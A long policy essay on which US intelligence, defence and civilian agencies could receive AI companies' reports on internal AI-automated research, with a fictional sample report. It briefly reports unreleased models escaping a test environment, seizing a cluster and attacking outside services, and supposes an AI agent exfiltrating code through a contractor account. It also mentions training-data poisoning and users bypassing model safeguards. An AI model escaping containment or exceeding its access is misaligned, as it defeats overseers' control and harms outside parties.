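# Intelligence and defense agencies as recipients of reports on AI companies' internal research

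## What the reports contain and which security agencies could receive them

In an internal AI research report, a company tells the government how it uses AI, including unreleased models, to do AI research, and what that research finds. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are handing a growing share of their own research to those systems, and governments want to know how far this has gone. In the United States, the possible recipients include civilian bodies, such as the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, and security agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA already takes part in classified testing of new models under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Whether a security agency is a good recipient depends first on what the reports contain.

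### AI research with undisclosed models

An undisclosed model is an AI system that its developer uses internally before announcing or releasing it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed July 2025 workshop of company researchers, officials and academics, found that companies often use new models to advance their own research before releasing them to the public.

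That research involves both engineering (writing code, fixing bugs and monitoring training runs) and science (choosing hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which results to believe). AI took on the engineering first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems by May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the single debugging flag responsible, which would have taken a person two or three days.

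Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Humans still did most of the work of choosing which problems to pursue. The company's charts plot Mythos Preview twice, once for when only insiders had access and once for its release, so the model was already doing Anthropic's research while outsiders were still judging the company by an older model.

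Companies have decent reasons for the delay, since safety testing alone can take months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds a commercial reason, which is that a company whose model speeds up research gains little by selling it to competitors. Outsiders learn what happens inside these companies almost entirely from what the companies choose to publish, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. They worry that research could speed up greatly inside a company for some time, with few visible effects until the resulting systems appear. They also say that better data might not settle the matter, because the workshop's optimists and sceptics about rapid progress started from different assumptions about how research works, and each camp could interpret the same new numbers as consistent with its own view. Reports will give a government more information, but its experts may still disagree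 about what it means.

### Three current measurements

Automated AI research, in the strict sense, is AI research and development that AI systems do with little or no human labour. Toner and colleagues use the term more loosely, to cover any use of AI that speeds up the work.

Anthropic could truthfully have given the government very different figures for AI's share of its research in August 2026, depending on whether it counted work that AI collaborated on, led or ran fully autonomously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular public figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The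 Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, carried by KSL, gives the starting point as 1% in March. It also reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research work and ran no part of it fully autonomously.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, measured how fast the models themselves are improving. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that, on tasks with a clear specification, Anthropic was probably improving its models at roughly double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by 3 times. Part of the evidence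 is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR based its conclusion partly on undisclosed models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to sustain.

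In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI warns in the same post that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such metrics, because research has other bottlenecks.

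An official could not tell from Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 which company was further along, because the first is a share of work and the second is a ratio of effort. Neither can be converted into METR's rate of improvement, and staff impressions are even harder to convert. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees, voting by emoji in informal polls, estimated that the best internal model sped them up about twelvefold on average, while METR's figure for the models was two.

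What an agency learns also depends on which version of a report it receives. In August 2026, Brinsa writes, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Although nobody had lied to the public, the public text gave readers less reason to think the models were close to a threshold. That difference is much of the case for a confidential report to somebody in government.

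### A sample report

The example below is a fictional report that a US developer sends to the government at the end of a quarter, and **every figure in it is invented**. We use it to trace how one report could move through the agencies.

- **Part (a), capability scores.** An undisclosed model, in use by the company's researchers for nine weeks, completes 71% of an in-house set of software tasks that take a skilled person several days. Its predecessor managed 48%. In a hacking exercise it takes over a simulated corporate network in 9 of 20 attempts, against 2 of 20 before.
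- **Part (b), automation and speed-up.** AI systems led 40% of research and development work, up from 25% in the previous quarter. The company estimates that its models are improving 2.2 times as fast as two years earlier, and gives a range of 1.5 to 3. An annex lists what is slowing the research down and forecasts the next model's scores.
- **Part (c), a new method.** Four pages describe a training method that reaches the old model's scores with a third of the computing power. In another quarter this part might hold a scientific finding instead, for example a weakness in a widely used form of encryption.
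- **Part (d), a suspected intrusion.** Over eleven days, a contractor's account copied 340 gigabytes of training code to an outside address. The company has suspended the account. It does not know whether the contractor did this, whether somebody stole the contractor's password, or whether one of its own AI agents was using the account in a way nobody intended.

The last possibility in part (d) is plausible. In October 2026, the NSA and other agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent. One of its examples is an agent moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system.

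### Who a leak would harm

The METR assessment provides rare evidence of what a company fears from disclosure, because Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information and METR was allowed to tell readers that it had. Anthropic kept the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

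In the sample report, those cuts fall mostly on part (c) and the annex to part (b). The training method is the part of the document most valuable to a competitor. It is also the easiest to leak, because a reader can remember the gist of four pages, whereas stealing a model means copying an enormous set of files. A leak would first hurt the company that paid for the discovery. If the reader works for a foreign developer, the United States would also lose some of its lead, and anyone who hopes for a slower race would be worse off because another competitor had sped up. If part (c) had described a weakness in encryption instead, the harm would fall on everyone whose data that encryption protects, and the company might hardly be affected.

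The headline numbers in part (b) are less sensitive than the annex. Anthropic publishes comparable numbers of its own and allowed METR to publish others. A leak of "40%" and "2.2 times" would embarrass a company that had made milder public claims, but would do little other damage. A rival would gain more from the annex, because it could avoid the failed approaches described there and use the forecast to time a product launch.

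The scores in part (a) are dangerous mainly because, with dates attached, they show which model is worth stealing and when. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign government would have to steal a model while it was still internal if it wanted to reach the front of the field rather than follow closely behind. A successful theft would harm the owners of the networks that the model can break into.

Part (d) has no counterpart in METR's account. A leak of that part could prompt the intruder to wipe the traces, or ruin a contractor who turns out to be innocent. Other attackers would also learn that the company's defences had a weakness. Intrusions can also expose research secrets. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker with no known ties to any government got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how its researchers design models.

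Anthropic's redactions are an imperfect guide to what harm disclosure would cause, because they show what the company wished to withhold, and an interested party tends to withhold too much. METR recorded Anthropic's stated reason without endorsing it. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A voluntary report contains what the company is willing to have examined. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the missing evidence, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that it was commercially sensitive and useful to other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

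An outside evaluator has seen the evidence, but a committee of parliament has been refused it. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full report. The other option is to give it to an executive branch agency that routinely keeps secrets, which is the obvious appeal of the security agencies.

### The possible recipients

The **NSA** describes its work as cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence means collecting and reading the communications of foreign governments, armies and other targets abroad. For cybersecurity, the agency protects the networks that carry military and intelligence secrets and advises the companies that supply the armed forces. It is the natural agency to ask whether a foreign laboratory already has the method in part (c), or whether a finding about encryption puts government systems at risk. It is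 poorly suited to finding out who was using the contractor's account, because it is not a domestic security service and the law restricts what it may collect on people inside the United States.

The NSA's cybersecurity arm includes the **AI Security Center**, which the agency's site was calling the Super Intelligence Security Center by late 2026. The NSA gave it the goal of defending the nation's AI by working with industry, universities and other agencies, using intelligence about what adversaries are trying. Its job is closer to the subject of the sample report than that of any other office in the security agencies. Its published work, such as the October guidance on AI incidents, is mostly advice to other organisations on how to protect themselves.

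The NSA is part of the **Defense Department**, which official documents from 2026 call the Department of War. The department trains, equips and commands the armed forces and also buys AI, so its officials would read part (a) partly as news about a coming product, which civilian testing offices have little reason to do.

The **Office of the Director of National Intelligence** oversees the intelligence agencies but does not run most of them. Congress created it after the attacks of September 2001, when investigators found that agencies had failed to share what they knew. The director advises the president, sets priorities for the agencies and supervises assessments that draw on all of them. If several companies filed reports and several agencies held relevant intelligence, policymakers would turn to this office for a single assessment. The office cannot send network defenders to a company or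 make arrests.

Those belong to the **FBI**, which is part of the Justice Department and leads counterintelligence inside the United States. Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping foreign spying, theft and sabotage. FBI agents can interview the contractor in part (d), obtain a warrant for the records of the outside address and build a criminal case. Catching a spy in a San Francisco laboratory would usually be the FBI's job rather than the NSA's. The NSA might contribute evidence from the foreign side, such as intercepted messages in which a foreign service discusses the stolen code.

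The least known candidate is the **Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency**, another part of the Defense Department. It investigates people who need security clearances and inspects cleared contractors, the companies that hold classified contracts. It has experience judging a company's physical security, staff vetting and handling of classified documents. But it has no authority over a developer that does no classified work, and even at a cleared company its job is to protect government secrets, which may have nothing to do with the servers where researchers train new models.

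The main civilian alternative at the federal level is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier AI. The standards agency NIST runs it, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives reports of serious AI incidents under state law.

None of these bodies can handle every part of the sample report. CAISI can interpret the scores but does not gather intelligence abroad, and the FBI can investigate the intruder but cannot judge whether a 2.2-fold speed-up is alarming.

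### Four roles of a recipient

A law or agreement will usually name one recipient, the body the company addresses its report to, but the term "recipient" can cover four different roles.

Somebody has to *hold* the report, which means storing it, controlling who opens it and answering for it if it leaks. This requires secure buildings and vetted staff, but no understanding of AI. Holding a report has no benefit by itself, and it creates a risk of leaks. An agency that files the sample report and never reads it has still exposed part (c) to another group of insiders.

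*Analysing* the report means working out whether it is true and what it implies. For parts (a) and (b), the analyst needs to know how benchmarks go wrong and why three measures of automation, each made honestly, can give different results. Few people in any government know this, and they don't have to work for the body that stores the report securely. Comparing part (c) with a foreign programme takes an additional kind of analyst with access to intelligence.

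*Acting* on it means doing something to or for someone outside the agency, such as warning the company that a foreign service is targeting its model, opening an investigation, or telling power grid operators to fix a flaw. Legal authority matters most here, and it is also what differs most between the agencies. An NSA analyst who spots the likely culprit in part (d) still has to pass the lead to the FBI. The FBI needs the access logs and the contractor's name, but not the forecasts in part (b).

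*Using* the information means applying it to the agency's own purposes. The military might plan a purchase around the scores in part (a). A codebreaking agency might keep an encryption weakness for its own use instead of having it fixed. NSA engineers might train their own models with the method in part (c). This is called secondary use when the purpose differs from the one for which the company reported the information. It is the role a company has the most trouble detecting. Agents contact the company during an investigation, and leaks tend to surface eventually, but a company can't see whether an agency has copied its training method inside a classified network.

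## How security agencies learn of internal AI research today

As of late 2026, no federal law requires an AI company to send the NSA or the Defense Department anything like the sample report. Officials at those agencies learn about internal research indirectly, when they test a model before its release, help a company secure its data centres, or buy AI for their own use.

Most of these routes give agencies access to a model rather than reports about research. An official with access can test how often the model breaks into a practice network. But testing won't show how much of the company's research the model does, or whether someone copied the company's training code last month. The company would have to report those things, and the agency would have to decide whether to believe the company.

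### When reports went to the Commerce Department

The United States had a reporting rule for about fifteen months. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, and how their models performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Because companies had to report during training, the rule covered models not yet known outside the company. CGTN (2026) describes the order as light-touch. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

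A second Biden document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divided up the testing. It made the AI Safety Institute, the civilian body now known as CAISI, the government's primary contact for AI developers and had it lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models before release. One ability the institute had to test for was automating the development of other dangerous models, which is close to the subject of an internal AI research report.

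The NSA's AI Security Center had the narrower job of building, within 120 days, the capacity for fast classified tests of whether a model could help with offensive hacking. The Energy Department did the same for nuclear risks. Every agency that tested a model had to share its results with the civilian institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Companies therefore dealt mainly with the civilian institute.

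### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The present system is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers new models.

Three officials had 60 days to build a classified benchmark that tests how well an AI model can hack. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the head of CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, whose institute was the companies' main contact in 2024, is now only one of the offices they consult.

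The NSA director decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Koopman is right about released models, which the NSA can test like any other customer. To label an undisclosed model, the NSA would have to learn that it exists and get access to it, and a company can decline to help with either.

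Under section 3 of the order, developers can ask the government whether a model still "under development" is covered. This is the only part of the section that applies to models before anyone has planned a release. The order doesn't define how early development begins or specify whether officials can test the model at that point or only hear about it.

A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which Trump publicly rejected hours before a planned signing. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The shorter window also means that the NSA may first see a model after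 the company has used it for research for months.

Access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A company could rely on the "use" requirement to forbid secondary use, for instance by insisting that the NSA only test its model. But the order leaves the terms to the framework, and under its general provisions nobody can enforce it against the government in court, so a company that wants real protection needs it in a signed agreement. The requirements also apply only to access. Section 3 has no similar protection for what a company tells officials while asking whether its model is covered, which is when details of internal research are most likely to come up.

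Under a clause in section 3, nothing in that section authorises the government to require a licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. The clause doesn't forbid a duty to report, since reporting is not a permit, but it doesn't create that duty either. A president who wanted compulsory reports would need some other legal basis, perhaps the one Biden used.

### What officials have put into practice

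On 4 August 2026, White House officials presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They do not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents, based on people familiar with the process and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Officials from several agencies run the review together, so the NSA is not the only agency that sees submitted models.

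The timing of submissions matters most for learning about internal research. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). If so, "under development" means very little in practice, and by the time officials see a model, the company's researchers may already be working with its successor.

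Nolan also notes the reported detail that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, and takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, a company that volunteered its best model would have to restrict its own researchers' use of it for up to a month, which few companies in a race would want to do. But the phrase could equally refer to government employees.

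Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, Kosiba did not name the companies in talks with the agency or disclose whether any of them had handed over an unreleased system. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's service, installing a version on government machines, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The NSA would not learn much from any of these about how a company does its research. Kosiba's remark is good evidence of what the agency wants, but it is weak evidence of what access the agency already has, and it did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running.

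An access programme can still become a reporting programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned companies that taking part might expose them to more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). An NSA tester who is surprised by a model's hacking score will naturally ask how the company achieved it. The answer might be the training method in part (c) of the sample report.

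### Partnerships with companies

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum. This ended the instruction that had made the civilian institute the companies' primary contact.

The new memorandum brings security officials closer to the companies partly through purchasing. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models, from several suppliers, broadly available to their staff. A month earlier, the Defense Department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Suppliers tell large customers about coming products, so procurement officers will hear about some models that the public doesn't know about.

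The other is protection. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the memorandum directs the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. That could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. If the fictional company asked the AI Security Center for help with the contractor's account in part (d), the center's engineers would learn which servers hold the stolen code and probably which model it trains. The company could decide how much to show them.

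### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describe four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

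A government analyst would find those reports very useful. They would cover undisclosed models, because monitoring starts during training, and an outsider would have examined the controls behind them. But the reports go no further than the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to any government body.

The accord is also not law and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They also report that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch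 over the whole enterprise".

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, among the members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

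Its announced job is to coordinate federal policy and to reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. That doesn't make it a recipient in the legal sense, but a company would find it hard to refuse a request from a group with that membership. Anything the company disclosed would go first to the head of the intelligence community and then to the president's staff, and CAISI could learn of it late or not at all.

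### Models never meant for release

The government's access window under Executive Order 14409 is measured back from a planned release. If a company builds a model only to do its own research, no release is planned, so the government gets no window. A company can also release a weaker version of a model and keep the strongest one for its staff.

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. The lag can be longer, as when OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it in December 2024. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so the government learns nothing about it through a framework built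 around releases.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

The America First Policy Institute bases most of its argument on a different episode. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could no longer provide its two most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. He imposed the ban under the department's export control powers, and it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic responded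 by cutting off every user, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. Commerce allowed selected partners and their foreign employees to regain access on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June.

According to a reportedly leaked copy, Lutnick's letter covered those two models by name. A foreign employee who could not use Mythos 5 could therefore have used a better successor, such as the institute's hypothetical "Mythos 5.5." Some reports suggest that a real successor finished training in late June and faced no controls.

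This is a good argument, but it supports reporting more than further controls. Commerce had already shown that it could restrict a model within days of hearing about a problem. If it left a successor alone because it didn't know about it, it needed information rather than another letter. The episode also gives companies a reason not to volunteer information, since Anthropic lost its main products for two weeks after officials learned of a weakness in them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the episode affects companies' compliance.

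### Monthly reports to the NSA, or a civilian hub

The America First Policy Institute offers three ways to close the gap.

1. Officials could read "under development" broadly. A company in the voluntary framework would then give them access to a model as soon as it matched or beat the best one the company already had, as measured by the classified benchmark.
2. The president could make that access compulsory for the top companies.
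3. The president could ask or require the companies to report regularly, for example monthly, on their best undisclosed models. The reports would go to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. They could include benchmark scores, how much computing power goes to running undisclosed models, weaknesses in the models and in the company's infrastructure, and "other relevant metrics".

The third option comes closest of any proposal to sending the NSA a report on internal AI research. It would give the agency part (a) of the sample report and some of the information underlying part (d). The agency would receive part (b), the share of research that AI performs, only if officials counted it among the other metrics.

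The institute wants models to go to "offices that can perform defensive hardening", such as the NSA and the Treasury, so that defenders have the newest hacking tools before attackers do. This is a strong reason to give the NSA access to a model but a much weaker one to send it a monthly report, because nobody can use a benchmark score to harden a network. The institute also concedes that its third option puts awareness ahead of hardening. Sending reports to the NSA therefore needs a different justification, such as the agency's knowledge of foreign spies.

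A thief could also use a monthly list of weaknesses to plan a theft, and at least three offices would have copies. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar worry about Executive Order 14409, under which sensitive model details could accumulate in federal systems and attract attackers.

IFP believes the government has a different shortage, of people who understand AI research. It wants CAISI to be the central hub for AI expertise and the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, with future executive orders making these roles clear. It recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. CAISI could also place its own staff inside the companies, where they would see which experiments researchers run and which they abandon more clearly than most written reports could show.

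Under this plan, the NSA keeps a large security role. It would advise companies on protecting themselves, help harden networks, and track AI-driven attacks across several companies at once. It would also tell CAISI how useful AI has been in the NSA's own codebreaking and hacking. The intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI developers and help US companies catch spies. As under the 2024 memorandum, the security agencies would pass information to the civilian centre.

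The America First Policy Institute also includes CAISI among its recipients and has recommended a budget of $50 million to $100 million for it, so the two think tanks are closer than this makes them sound. They differ more over secrecy. IFP wants companies to publish most of their figures on research automation voluntarily and to give some particularly sensitive items only to the government. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the general technical facts already. Anthropic evidently disagrees about some of them, given what it cut from METR's assessment. IFP makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, which would cover the training method in part (c).

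### Bills in Congress

The main frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would send reports to the Commerce Department. According to IFP's summary, developers would have to periodically file a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including whether internal use was involved. In a statement to readers of Nolan's newsletter, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, said the bill avoids the security agencies because AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

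A second bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, comes closer to covering automated AI research. It would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI. This requirement might cover the model in the sample report, although a company could dispute whether a model acts "unprompted" when researchers assign its work.

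The table applies the main instruments and proposals to the sample report.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | What the government would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 executive order | Rescinded | Commerce gets test results from part (a) and a description of the company's security |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | The NSA and other agencies can test the model in part (a) shortly before release |
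| June 2026 memorandum | Voluntary for companies | The AI Security Center may hear of part (d) if the company wants help |
| September 2026 accord | Voluntary | Nothing; reports go to the company's board |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Commerce gets a summary of risks from internal use; part (d) is reportable within 72 hours if it counts as a critical safety incident |
| Monthly reports (America First Policy Institute) | Proposal | The NSA, Treasury and CAISI get the scores in part (a) and the security weaknesses behind part (d) |

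None of these would require the company to hand over part (c). If its researchers found a cheaper training method or a weakness in widely used encryption, the company would decide which agency to tell and when.

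## What a counterintelligence agency can do with a report

The best reason to send reports to a security agency is that the company and the government each see only part of an espionage operation. The company in the sample report saw a contractor's account copy 340 gigabytes of training code to an outside address, but it can't tell who controls that address. An intelligence agency may already be intercepting the communications of whoever controls it, but won't know what they took, or from whom, unless somebody tells the agency.

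The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* applies this argument to undisclosed models. Companies lack the tools and legal powers to counter a foreign state. If officials know little about internal models, Chinese hackers who break into a company could know more about the best American AI than American leaders do.

The same reasoning applies to sabotage, which a company may find harder to notice because no files leave the company. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. If the damaged model helps to train its successors, they could inherit the fault.

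### The public evidence of spying

The best-documented campaigns involve distillation, training one model on the answers of a better one. Developers often do this with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare recounts. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on the practice. According to CyberInsider, the agencies traced campaigns running since at least late 2024 to six Chinese companies, which had sent millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

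Distillation only works on a model that outsiders can query. The advisory is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers want American capabilities and will use fake accounts to get them, but it doesn't show that anyone has accessed the companies' internal research.

The leading case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took thousands of pages on the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes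 Chhabria as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The theft counts stood, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

Two other cases from autumn 2026 have not reached a verdict. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October with hiding a recording device in a conference room, which officials called an attempt to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. In November, prosecutors charged a Russian national with stalking employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company for the Russian government. *Alleged Russian agent arrested for spying on Silicon Valley tech firm* (Ruffino, 2026) quotes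 an FBI official on the alleged methods, which included tracking devices and false identities.

Fortune (2024) reported that a suspected China-based group emailed malware to OpenAI staff, and that the company's defences stopped it. In *Nvidia investigating CEO Jensen Huang over reported links to accused Chinese spy*, Viviani (2026) writes that Nvidia is investigating Huang after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, though nobody has proved anything against him.

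No court has found in any of these cases that a foreign government stole an AI company's research. Successful espionage often goes undetected, so the public record surely understates the problem. But only people with access to classified material can say by how much, and they work for the agencies that would gain from receiving the reports.

### How research ideas leak

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how somebody might steal a research idea rather than a finished model. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as a technique or know-how that materially improves an AI system, which describes the training method in part (c) of the sample report. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can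 run a stolen model at once but needs chips and engineers to use a stolen method. With those, the thief can apply the method to every later model.

The team consulted twenty experts and listed 44 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. The experts rated each method for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. They worried most about people, including bribed staff, planted job applicants, and employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference or a party. They also thought an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These are the judgments of a small group rather than counts of real thefts, so they are better evidence of where companies are weak than of how often anyone attacks them.

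The study describes five levels of protection, one for each class of attacker.

- **Levels one and two** are ordinary good practice, such as encrypted disks and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it.
- **Level three** adds formal secrecy labels, monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour, and compartments that limit what each person knows.
- **Level four** is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. It requires shielded rooms, networks cut off from the internet and strict rules on foreign travel.
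- **Level five** might stop a state's top-priority operations. Researchers would need government-style clearances, could not work from home and might have to live on site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may need government help with some measures at the top two levels. Some of their experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential.

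The NSA has shielded rooms, isolated networks and cleared staff. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two of an earlier RAND scale for protecting models. A spy who wanted one company's training method would probably find it easier to steal from the company than from the NSA, so keeping another copy at the agency's Fort Meade headquarters might add little risk.

However, the sample report undoes some of the company's precautions. It puts the model's scores, the forecasts, the new method and a known weakness in the defences into one document, when a well-run company would let very few people see all four. The list of 44 includes extra copies of sensitive data with weaker protection.

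### Tracing the contractor's account

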